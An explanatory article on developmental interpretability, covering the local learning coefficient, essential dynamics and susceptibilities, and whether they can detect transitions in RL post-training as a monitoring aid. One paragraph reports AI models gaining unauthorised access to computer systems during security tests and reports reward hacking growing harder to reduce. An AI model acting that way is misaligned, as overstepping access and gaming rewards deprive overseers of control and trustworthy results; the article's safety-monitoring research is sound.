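# Detecting transitions in RL post-training with developmental interpretability and the local learning coefficient

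## The question and the tools

Developmental interpretability tries to understand neural networks by studying how they change during training, whereas most interpretability research examines a finished model. A developmental study compares checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training, to find when the model began to work differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes older roots of this approach in research from 2014 onwards. That research found that networks tend to learn the stronger correlations in their data earlier, so the order in which they learn gives information about the structure of the task.

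The field's main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the complexity of the solution a network has reached. Researchers estimate it at successive checkpoints and plot it over training. In small transformers trained on fixed data, plateaus in the LLC marked stages of development that were hard to see in the loss. It is much less settled whether the LLC and its companion methods can also find transitions in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. The most important case in practice is RL post-training, in which developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on rewards for responses it generates.

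### How a reward changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next in a text. In RL post-training, the trainer treats the model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then the product of its token probabilities,

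π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Researchers call one sampled response a rollout.

Each response the model generates receives a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it, each prompt comes with a reference answer, and a program returns 1 if the model's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The checker can also be a unit test or a theorem prover, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes. Other runs score responses with a second neural network, usually one trained to predict which responses people prefer.

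The trainer wants to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) times the reward r(x, y). Nobody can differentiate a theorem prover. But the sum depends on the model's parameters only through π, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Hence

∇ E[r] = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where both averages run over responses that the model itself samples. A handful of rollouts is enough for an estimate of the right-hand side: for each one, the trainer computes the direction in parameter space that would make that response more likely, and weights the direction by the reward. This is the policy gradient, and the plainest algorithm that follows it is REINFORCE.

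In practice, trainers usually replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the policy's average for the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while an advantage near zero produces little update, as *ExTra* (2026) notes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, estimates the average by sampling several responses to the same prompt. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the model attempts an arithmetic problem eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response receives an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives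 the same advantage, even the tokens of correct steps that led to a wrong answer because of a late mistake. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards produce no update, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) lists among the method's main limitations.

Most recipes add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken before RL began. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy, whose responses differ slightly from the ones it was just trained on.

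Behaviour can worsen during such runs, and the developers of the largest models want to know when it does. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also said it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it assessed model behaviour in smaller ones. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also reported that reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by means its designers did not intend, becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Developers could use an instrument that marked the onset of a change at a particular checkpoint, before anyone knew which behaviour to test for.

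### Why neural networks need a different statistics

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over about two decades. A Bayesian learner has a posterior, a distribution over all possible parameters w that gives more weight to those that fit the data better. In classical statistics, if the model is regular, the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the best parameter as the number of samples n grows. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and therefore invertible.

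The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. Its entry for parameters i and j is the average, over the data, of the product of the derivatives of log p(y | x, w) with respect to those two parameters. If the parameters can move in some direction without changing any prediction, the derivative of log p along that direction is zero for every data point. The matrix then maps a nonzero vector to zero, so it has no inverse.

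Neural networks have many such directions. For example, the network f(x) = a · max(0, bx) has a single hidden unit with the common ReLU activation, max(0, ·). Doubling b and halving a leaves the output the same for every x. More generally, the pair (a, b) can move along a whole curve without changing the function.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on applying the theory to deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that this rescaling is enough to show that a network is singular (that is, not regular), but that this is a rather boring fact in itself. If rescaling were the only degeneracy, meaning the only way to vary the parameters without changing the network's input–output behaviour, one could divide it out and use the textbook theory. He is interested in the different kinds of degeneracy found in different regions of parameter space, which correspond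 to different ways of doing the task.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures that freedom by volume. For a parameter w∗ at a local minimum of the loss, V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w∗ by less than a tolerance ε. When ε is small, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, with an additional logarithmic factor in some cases, and the exponent λ is the LLC.

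One-parameter losses show how this works. If L(w) = w², the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so the acceptable interval has length 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If L(w) = w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long, and the second is longer because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum. Making the tolerance sixteen times smaller shrinks the w² interval to a quarter of its length and the w⁴ interval to half. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss set each time the tolerance is halved, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. A solution with a lower LLC is therefore simpler, in the sense that its parameters can be specified less precisely.

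The LLC does not depend on how steep the loss is. For L(w) = 100w², the interval where the loss is below ε is ten times shorter than for w², but it still shrinks as ε^(1/2). For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, warn against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin. When the loss is a sum of separate terms in different parameters, their contributions add. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, each quartic one 1/4, and a direction the model does not use contributes nothing. A regular model with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2 at its minimum, and a singular one can have far less. Contributions do not add this way when the terms are multiplied. At the origin, w₁²w₂⁴ has a coefficient of 1/4 and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has 1/2, but all second derivatives of both are zero there, so a complexity measure that uses only the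 Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) cannot distinguish them.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables does not change the LLC. A complexity measure should have this property, because the same model should not look more complex in different coordinates. They also note that in singular models, unlike regular ones, the exponent depends on the data distribution that defines the loss. This dependence is harmless when the dataset is fixed.

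### Loss against complexity

The same exponent affects where the posterior concentrates. The posterior weight of a region U of parameter space is proportional to the integral over U of exp(−nLₙ(w)) times the prior density, where Lₙ is the average loss on the n samples. The free energy Fₙ(U) is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

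A rough calculation gives the form of the free energy. Pull the value at the minimum, exp(−nLₙ(w∗)), out of the integral. What remains is the integral of exp(−n × excess loss), and only parameters with an excess loss below about 1/n contribute much to it. Their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives

Fₙ(U) ≈ n Lₙ(w∗) + λ log n.

Watanabe proved this for singular models, with remaining terms that grow more slowly than log n. In a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory, shows where the classical derivation fails for networks. The derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic and evaluates a Gaussian integral, which requires the Fisher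 information matrix to be invertible.

In the formula, n multiplies the loss and only log n multiplies the complexity, so the balance between them shifts as data accumulate. Compare a simple region, with loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁, to a complex one with a lower loss L₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Their free energies are equal when

n L₁ + λ₁ log n = n L₂ + λ₂ log n,

and rearranging gives the critical sample size n∗:

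n∗ / log n∗ = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂).

The simple region has the greater weight below n∗, and the complex region has the greater weight above it. For example, if the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the ratio is 1,000 and n∗ is about 9,100 samples. The changeover is quick because the posterior weight depends exponentially on the free energy. The simple region has roughly 19,000 times the weight of the complex one at 8,000 samples, but by 10,000 samples the complex region has roughly 2,700 times the weight of the simple one.

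A jump of this kind is a Bayesian phase transition. The calculation leaves out the slower-growing terms, which can matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends the theory to RL, points out that a different prior can delay or eliminate such a transition. The more serious gap is that gradient descent does not compute a posterior. A training run moves one point through parameter space, and an observer sees a dynamical transition, a rapid change between plateaus. Elliott and colleagues adopt the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis from earlier work on supervised learning. Under this hypothesis, each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same regions of parameter space.

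Nobody has proved the hypothesis. Filan objected to Murfet that the loss curves of large language models mostly slope down smoothly, without the steps one would expect from a series of phase transitions. Murfet replied that a smooth loss curve can hide structure that develops in stages, and that models of about three million parameters do develop this way, but he acknowledged that it was still unclear whether the prediction holds for very large models. He described the move from Bayesian learning to gradient descent as a prediction, made by assuming that the two processes are similar and then tested by experiment. The case for using the LLC to detect stages is therefore empirical.

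### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues sample. Their estimator is

λ̂(w∗) = nβ [ E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w∗) ],

where the expectation is the average loss of random parameters near the checkpoint w∗, under a distribution proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²). The constant β is an inverse temperature, which the theory sets to 1/log n, and γ is the strength of a pull that keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. In effect one jostles the parameters and measures how far the loss rises. It rises less around a simple solution.

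The estimator gives the right answers on the one-parameter examples. If we ignore the pull, the sampling distribution for L(w) = w² is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For L(w) = w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

For a network the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. The chain starts at the checkpoint, and each step changes the parameters by

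Δw = −(η/2) [ nβ ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w∗) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where Lₘ is the loss on a random minibatch of m examples and η is the step size. One averages the losses along the chain, subtracts the loss at the checkpoint and multiplies by nβ. Hoogland and colleagues put the number of samples for a robust estimate between a hundred and ten thousand per checkpoint, each at about the price of one training step, with memory for one more copy of the weights.

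The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings. When n is large, the theoretical value of β requires a step size so small that the gradient term dominates the noise, so Hoogland and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature and replaced n/log n with m/log m. If the step size is too large, the chains diverge. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, they move to a better solution nearby, where the sampled loss may fall below the loss at the checkpoint and make the estimate negative. Settings that work well at the end of training can still fail at earlier checkpoints. The absolute value of an estimate therefore means little apart from the settings that produced it, and the useful information is usually in the shape of the curve over training at fixed settings.

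There is decent evidence that the estimator measures something real. Lau and colleagues found it accurate in deep linear networks, where the true coefficient is known from theory, and ran it on such networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for ResNet18, an image classifier, but the estimate distinguished training runs that the training loss could not, since most had a loss close to zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC and better test accuracy.

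The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but a network partway through training may not be at one. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at such checkpoints anyway. Their defence was that the stages they found this way agreed with changes in behaviour and internal structure that they could measure by other means.

### Essential dynamics

A companion method, essential dynamics, applies principal component analysis (PCA) to a model's outputs over the course of training. PCA is a standard way to find the few directions along which data vary most. Essential dynamics requires neither a loss nor parameter sampling. The name comes from molecular dynamics, where Amadei and colleagues introduced the technique in 1993.

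The first step is to run every checkpoint on the same fixed set of inputs and write each checkpoint's outputs as one long row of numbers. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used 512 input sequences with 16 predictions each, so every checkpoint was a point with 8,192 coordinates. Stacking the rows, subtracting the mean and applying PCA yields a few leading components. Plotting the checkpoints along these components in training order gives a curve, and a sharp turn in it suggests that the outputs have started to change in a new way. Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to many models jointly and saw some of the curves bend towards a general solution before turning towards one specialised to the training tasks.

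Such curves are easy to over-interpret. Carroll and colleagues caution that PCA of time series needs careful interpretation, and the two components they plotted accounted for 27.5% of the variance. PCA also projects a high-dimensional random walk to smooth, regular arcs, even though the walk has no stages. The method uses only outputs, so it cannot detect a reorganisation of the parameters that leaves the outputs on the chosen inputs unchanged.

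### What reinforcement learning disturbs

Both methods were developed on supervised training, where the dataset is fixed and the loss can be evaluated at any parameter value. Some of these conditions don't hold in RL.

The LLC depends on the data distribution, which shifts during RL because every update changes which responses the model writes. The gradients are also noisy, since each one comes from a limited number of rollouts, often with a single bit of reward for an entire response, and SGLD would need a long series of these gradients at every checkpoint. Finally, there may be no fixed loss landscape to measure. The LLC is an exponent for how volume shrinks around a point, and such an exponent makes sense only if a single function assigns a loss to every nearby parameter setting. In RL, the trainer builds the loss for each policy-gradient step from the current policy's rollouts.

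## Stages found in two small transformers trained on fixed data

The best evidence that the LLC can find stages of training comes from models trained on a fixed dataset, which removes most of these difficulties. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed two small transformers through training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a later version of their paper on in-context learning. They divided each run into stages using only the LLC curve, then looked for changes in behaviour or internal structure to interpret the stages. A study of an RL run would have to do both to be equally convincing.

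### Two models and one rule

The larger model is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters. It has two layers of eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it lacks the feed-forward blocks that most language models have between attention layers. Other researchers had already worked out how models of this design use context, so Hoogland and colleagues knew of at least one internal structure to look for. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

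The smaller model has about 52,000 parameters and performs linear regression. Each training sequence has its own hidden vector t of four random numbers. The sequence contains eight examples, each with a random input x and an output y equal to t · x plus noise, and the model must predict each y from its x and the examples before it. Because t is new in every sequence, the model cannot store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses its input to improve at a task without changing its weights. Language models also learn in context, and they often acquire the ability suddenly.

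Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. A boundary is therefore a plateau, and a stage is the rise or fall between two plateaus. The rule comes from an analogy with Bayesian learning, where complexity should hold steady while the posterior stays at one solution and change when the posterior moves to another. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for a slope "close to zero", but once these are set, the procedure needs no further human judgment.

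The rule gave five stages for each model. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. In three of the five runs, the last language-model stage split in two. The researchers drew no conclusion from such splits because LLC estimates are noisy late in training.

### What changed in each stage

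Hoogland and colleagues reported the language model's changes in loss and LLC in the first version of their paper. The last column of the table lists the other changes they found.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Token positions begin to matter; the model learns common short sequences |
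| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First part of the induction circuit begins to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction circuit forms fully; in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None reported |

During LM1, the model's predictions moved towards the bigram frequencies of the training text, or how often each token follows each other token. These are the best predictions a model can make from the current token alone. To test whether the model used position in LM2, Hoogland and colleagues set its position information to zero. This barely changed the loss before step 900 but clearly raised it afterwards. They also compared the model's loss on the last token of 1,000 common short sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. During LM2, its advantage grew sharply on sequences of three and four tokens ("Python" is four tokens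 in this model's vocabulary).

The induction circuit, which develops during LM3 and LM4, lets a model continue a pattern that has appeared once in the text. It needs attention heads in both layers. A head in the first layer attends to the preceding token, so each position stores information about the token before it. A head in the second layer uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model predicts the token that followed it. For example, after "Dursley" has appeared once, the model can complete the name when its first token appears again.

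Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of attention on sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word patterns could not produce the effect. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the preceding token over LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads developed the matching behaviour in LM4. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. The difference became more negative during LM4, so the extra context was helping more. The total loss fell by only 0.40 in this stage, about 9% of its fall over the whole run, so someone watching only the loss could easily have missed the change.

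During LR1, the regression model moved toward predicting zero for every input, and it came closest around step 1,000, when the stage ended. Zero is the best guess that ignores the examples, because the hidden vectors average to zero. In-context learning appeared in LR2, which lasted until step 40,000. During LR3 and LR4, which together lasted until step 320,000, the model continued to improve on typical sequences but lost accuracy on unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5.

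This evidence supports the stages, but less exactly than the table may suggest. Hoogland and colleagues chose what to measure after they had found the boundaries, and with enough measurements something will change during any stretch of training. The changes also match the boundaries only roughly. For instance, the regression model stopped getting better at using later examples to refine its predictions around step 23,000, long before LR2 ended.

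A stage boundary also tends to come at the end of a development. The heads that later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared internal directions near the start of LM2, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. A developer who waited for the plateau at the end of LM4 would learn that the model had developed in-context learning only when an ordinary test could already show it. To get early warning, the developer would have to react to the slope of the curve during a stage, but Hoogland and colleagues did not test how reliably a slope predicts what is forming.

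A comparison with the Hessian makes a stronger case for the LLC in particular. Hoogland and colleagues tracked two common measures of curvature for the regression model, the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalue. These did not reveal three of the four boundaries. The curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. It began to rise around step 120,000, although the LLC continued to fall through LR4.

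### Stages in which the LLC fell

In three of the ten stages (LM3, LR3 and LR4), the LLC, a measure of model complexity, fell while the loss continued to improve. A detector that flagged only upward jumps in the LLC would miss these stages.

Hoogland and colleagues have a partial explanation for the regression model. Just before its output, the model normalises 64 internal values, multiplies each by a learned weight γᵢ and adds a learned bias βᵢ. The next layer multiplies the result by another weight uᵢ. Value i therefore contributes

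uᵢ(γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ)

to the prediction, where zᵢ is the normalised value. If γᵢ and βᵢ are both zero, uᵢ can take any value without changing the prediction, so it no longer adds to the LLC.

Many of the γᵢ fell to around zero during LR3 and LR4, and the model's prediction came to depend on a handful of internal values. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers. Hoogland and colleagues trained this model without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of pushing a network towards simpler solutions, so the simplification came from the training process. They also saw attention heads settle into patterns that did not depend on the input, which may have lowered the LLC further.

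The argument about uᵢ is exact only when the other weights are zero, and in practice some were merely small. Hoogland and colleagues also did not show that the collapse accounts for the whole fall in the LLC. They understand the fall in LM3 even less, and suggest that it may be related to interactions between heads. A one-layer language model that they trained for comparison had a similar fall between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in its loss, but they did not investigate it closely.

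These stages also fit the Bayesian account badly. Moving to a simpler solution with equal loss does lower the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would have put most of its weight on the simpler solution from the start. Gradient descent evidently does something like settling on a needlessly complex solution first and then simplifying it. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of this an open problem.

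### Turning points in the outputs

In the first version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues also applied essential dynamics to both models. They reduced each model's outputs over training to a three-dimensional curve, which captured about 78% of the variance for each model. They searched each curve for sharp turns and for places where it briefly circled a fixed point. A single two-dimensional view can create such features by accident, so they counted a feature only if it appeared at the same time in every view.

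The language model had two of these turning points, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4 at 6,500 and 17,000 steps. The regression model had three, at its first three stage boundaries. Essential dynamics found five of the eight boundaries between stages. Agreement between two different methods is some evidence that the boundaries are real. However, essential dynamics missed the end of LM1, which followed the largest fall in the loss. The later version of the paper omits the method.

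### From posteriors to gradient descent

The case for treating LLC plateaus as stage boundaries depends on an analogy between adding samples in the free-energy formula and taking more gradient steps in training. The two are at least related in Hoogland and colleagues' experiments, since each model saw its data only once and every step used new samples. But a gradient step moves one set of parameters a short distance, whereas a posterior's probability mass can shift to a distant region as soon as that region becomes favourable.

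The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which links each dynamical transition to a Bayesian one, comes from a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues. A Bayesian transition need not have a matching dynamical one, because gradient descent may never reach a region of high posterior probability. Their study used small autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Bayesian inference and gradient descent both switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did.

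Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. They trained these on the same kind of regression problem, but drew the hidden vectors from a fixed list of M vectors, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. Such a model can use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any hidden vector. It can also memorise the list and weight each entry by how well it fits the examples so far. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution but does worse on vectors not on the list.

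For intermediate M, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved away towards the memorised list, and their loss on new vectors fell and then rose. The free-energy formula predicts this order because ridge regression is the simpler solution and memorising is the more accurate one. As M grows, the predictions of the two solutions converge, so their difference in loss shrinks. The formula for the critical sample size divides by this difference, so the changeover should come later for larger M. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the competing solutions, and the estimates supported this explanation.

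Stages can also arise without involving a posterior. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that learn to predict a token from a fixed number of preceding ones. It shows that solutions using fewer preceding tokens than the task requires are close to stationary points of the loss, so the gradient there is almost zero. A model that reaches such a solution stays near it for a long time because its updates are small. This could explain why a model relies on token pairs for a while before it learns longer sequences. This explanation is compatible with the Bayesian one, but it makes a pause followed by rapid change weak evidence for a Bayesian transition.

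A sceptic could accept these measurements and still doubt that the LLC is useful. Researchers could have found each language-model stage by testing how well the checkpoints predicted bigrams, common sequences and repeated names. They could also explain the order of the stages by what each ability requires, since predicting common sequences requires position information and the second half of the induction circuit needs the first. Each ability would improve along its own S-shaped curve once its requirements were in place. A large model would have thousands of overlapping curves of different sizes, and their sum might have no plateaus.

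The best reply is that the LLC does not require a list of abilities to test. The collapse in LR3 and LR4 is a good example, because few people would have thought to track a regression model's normalisation weights, and the curvature measures did not show where LR4 ended. The reply is weaker for the language model, because researchers already knew about most of the structures used to interpret its stages.

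Hoogland and colleagues expect that in large models, only major changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, will appear as separate stages in the LLC of the whole network. Wang and colleagues therefore used refined LLCs in later work on how attention heads differentiate and specialise. Refined LLCs allow only one component's weights to vary, or measure the loss on a different data distribution. They give each head its own curve, so a change in one head is less likely to be hidden by changes elsewhere. They do not help if a behaviour develops across most of the network.

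### Grokking, where the dataset never grows

In grokking, a model fits its training data early, performs badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts to get them right. This is a hard case for the Bayesian analogy because the number of training examples, n, stays constant, so growth in n cannot explain when the switch happens.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, respond by applying the theory more narrowly. They use the LLC to determine which of several solutions with almost no training loss a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not to explain the timing of the move, which they treat as dependent on the optimiser. They argue that the Bayesian preference still matters because noise often makes gradient descent behave approximately like sampling from a posterior.

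They worked with a network small enough for exact calculation. It adds two numbers modulo a prime p and has K hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. Provided that K is not too large, the LLC of a typical exact solution is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The network has 3pK parameters. Each neuron has one redundant direction, because multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c² doesn't change the network's output. This is the uninteresting rescaling that Murfet described. The formula subtracts these K directions from the parameter count and halves the result, so for p = 7 and K = 10, λ = (210 − 10)/2 = 100. The LLC falls further below half the parameter count at special solutions. Cullen and colleagues argue that, under some regularity conditions, a solution that effectively uses only four distinct neurons has the same LLC as a typical four-neuron network, which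 is 40 here.

In their account, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one. Consistent with this, LLC estimates from the training data alone tracked the start of generalisation in their experiments and correlated with how severe the grokking was under different training settings. This is encouraging for monitoring a run without knowing which test to apply. But tracking a change as it happens is easier than predicting it, and the evidence comes from a shallow network on an arithmetic task.

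A rise or fall in the LLC does not show whether a model is getting better at unfamiliar inputs, so someone who sees a transition in the curve still has to find out what the model has learned. In grokking, the LLC fell as the model began to generalise. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, it fell as the model became less reliable on large inputs. In Carroll and colleagues' transformers, the move to a more complex solution made predictions worse for new tasks.

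### What fixed data made easy

Because they used a single fixed loss, Hoogland and colleagues could measure every checkpoint in the same way. They set aside a million lines of text for estimating the language model's LLC. They also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so every estimate used the same batches and the same added noise. This made the LLC curve smoother and meant that differences between checkpoints came from the models.

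The two transformers' samples were also close to independent. The theory assumes fully independent samples, but a transformer makes many predictions from overlapping parts of one sequence. Hoogland and colleagues checked whether this mattered by estimating the regression model's LLC with a loss that satisfies the assumption. The checkpoints stayed in the same order by LLC, and only the last one had a noticeably different value. RL departs from the assumption more seriously, because the parameters that the sampler perturbs also determine which responses the model produces.

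Finally, evaluating the loss took little compute. One forward pass over an existing text of 1,024 tokens gives about a thousand predictions to compare with the correct next token. Even so, the LLC estimates for the language model took around 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six to train it. Each checkpoint needed 400,000 texts, from 20 sampling chains of 200 steps with 100 texts per step. An RL study that copied this procedure directly would have to generate and score 400,000 new responses at every checkpoint.

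## Internal changes in the gridworld agent that its behaviour does not show

To measure an LLC in RL, Elliott and colleagues replaced the loss with regret, which is the best attainable expected reward minus the expected reward of the current policy. If the distribution of starting situations stays fixed, regret has a single value for every parameter setting, so it provides a fixed landscape even though the policy generates its own data. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, they applied this to a small network trained in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares, and found that the agent's LLC jumped when its regret dropped. A developer who already watches the reward would learn little from such a jump, because the reward curve shows the same event. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues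 (2026) searched the same kind of agent for changes that the reward curve misses. Their results are the best evidence so far that developmental interpretability can reveal something in RL that a reward curve does not, although several of them contradicted the researchers' predictions.

The agent, a mouse in a grid, earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. It typically moves up or left at random in phase 1, heads for the top-left corner (where the cheese is in some training episodes) in phase 2, and goes straight to the cheese wherever it is in phase 3.

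### What a susceptibility measures

A susceptibility measures how the refined LLC of one component would respond to a small change in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Structural Inference* (2025). The term comes from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. Elliott and colleagues adapted the method to RL by changing how often episodes begin in a given state s, which is one placement of the mouse and cheese.

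Let G(w) be the regret over ordinary episodes and Gₛ(w) the regret over episodes that start in s. If a small share h of the episodes moves to s, the regret becomes G + h(Gₛ − G). For a component C, such as one layer, let O(w) be the amount by which the regret exceeds its value at the checkpoint when only C's weights vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of O over nearby parameters changes with h, divided by nβ:

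χ(s) = (1/nβ) · d E[O]/dh at h = 0 = −Cov(O, Gₛ − G).

The derivative equals a covariance because the average is taken over a generalized posterior, a distribution that weights each setting w by the prior times exp(−nβG(w)). Moving a share h of the episodes to s multiplies this weight by exp(−nβh(Gₛ − G)), so settings that do comparatively well from s gain weight. If these settings also tend to have a high O, the average of O rises. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to every starting state from SGLD samples around the original checkpoint, without retraining the agent or sampling again for each state.

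Suppose the sampler found only two settings, A and B, with equal weight. At A, O is 0.1 and the regret from s is 0.05 higher than the ordinary regret. At B, O is 0.3 and the regret from s is 0.05 lower. The covariance is −0.005, so the susceptibility is +0.005. Starting more episodes in s would shift weight towards B and raise the average of O above 0.2.

Multiplying the average of O by nβ gives an estimate of the refined LLC. Elliott and colleagues therefore interpret a positive susceptibility as a sign that more episodes from s would make the component more complex, and a negative one as a sign that they would make it simpler. They note that this interpretation is informal. The exact LLC is a rational number and cannot change by tiny amounts, so a susceptibility describes the landscape at the sampler's temperature.

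The network has 197,444 parameters, which the researchers divided into six components. Three convolutional blocks process the image of the grid, two fully connected layers combine their output, and a policy layer gives the probabilities of the four moves. Each of the 14,520 possible starting states has six susceptibilities, one for each component. The environment is small enough for the researchers to calculate each sample's regret exactly, which removes a source of noise that a language-model run would have.

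### Which layers changed

During phase 1, the last two layers had the largest refined LLCs. This makes sense because the agent was ignoring the grid and its convolutional blocks had no effect on its moves. These blocks accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the susceptibilities. When the agent entered phase 2 and began to use its input, the LLCs of the convolutional blocks rose sharply and became the largest. The LLCs of all six components then peaked as the agent entered phase 3.

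The LLC curves for individual layers show where in the network a change took place, which the reward and the whole-network LLC cannot. The convolutional LLCs rose as the behaviour changed, so the curves did not signal the change in advance.

More surprisingly, the phase 1 susceptibilities separated states from which random moves up and left could reach the cheese from states where they could not, even though the agent behaved the same way in both. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a latent understanding of the environment's geometry. A simpler explanation is that a small change in the policy changes the reward when the cheese is within reach, whereas from most other states the agent earns nothing either way. The regret can therefore separate the two groups even if nothing inside the network distinguishes them.

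### The streak states

A few of the states where the phase 1 agent earned nothing had susceptibilities about four times as large as those of comparable unrewarded states. In these few, the cheese lay just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse started on the left wall, or the cheese lay just below the corner and the mouse started on the top row. The researchers called these states streaks because they formed thin lines in a plot of the susceptibilities.

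Elliott and colleagues suspected that the streak states helped the agent reach phase 3. They tested this by removing those states from training. In a control group, they instead removed the mirror-image states around the bottom-right corner.

| States removed | Runs | Reached phase 3 by step 5,000 | Reached phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
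| Streak states | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the final streak result is 58% to 76%, well below the control group's 83% to 95%. This is a large effect for removing about twenty of the 14,520 states, and the control rules out the number of states removed as the explanation.

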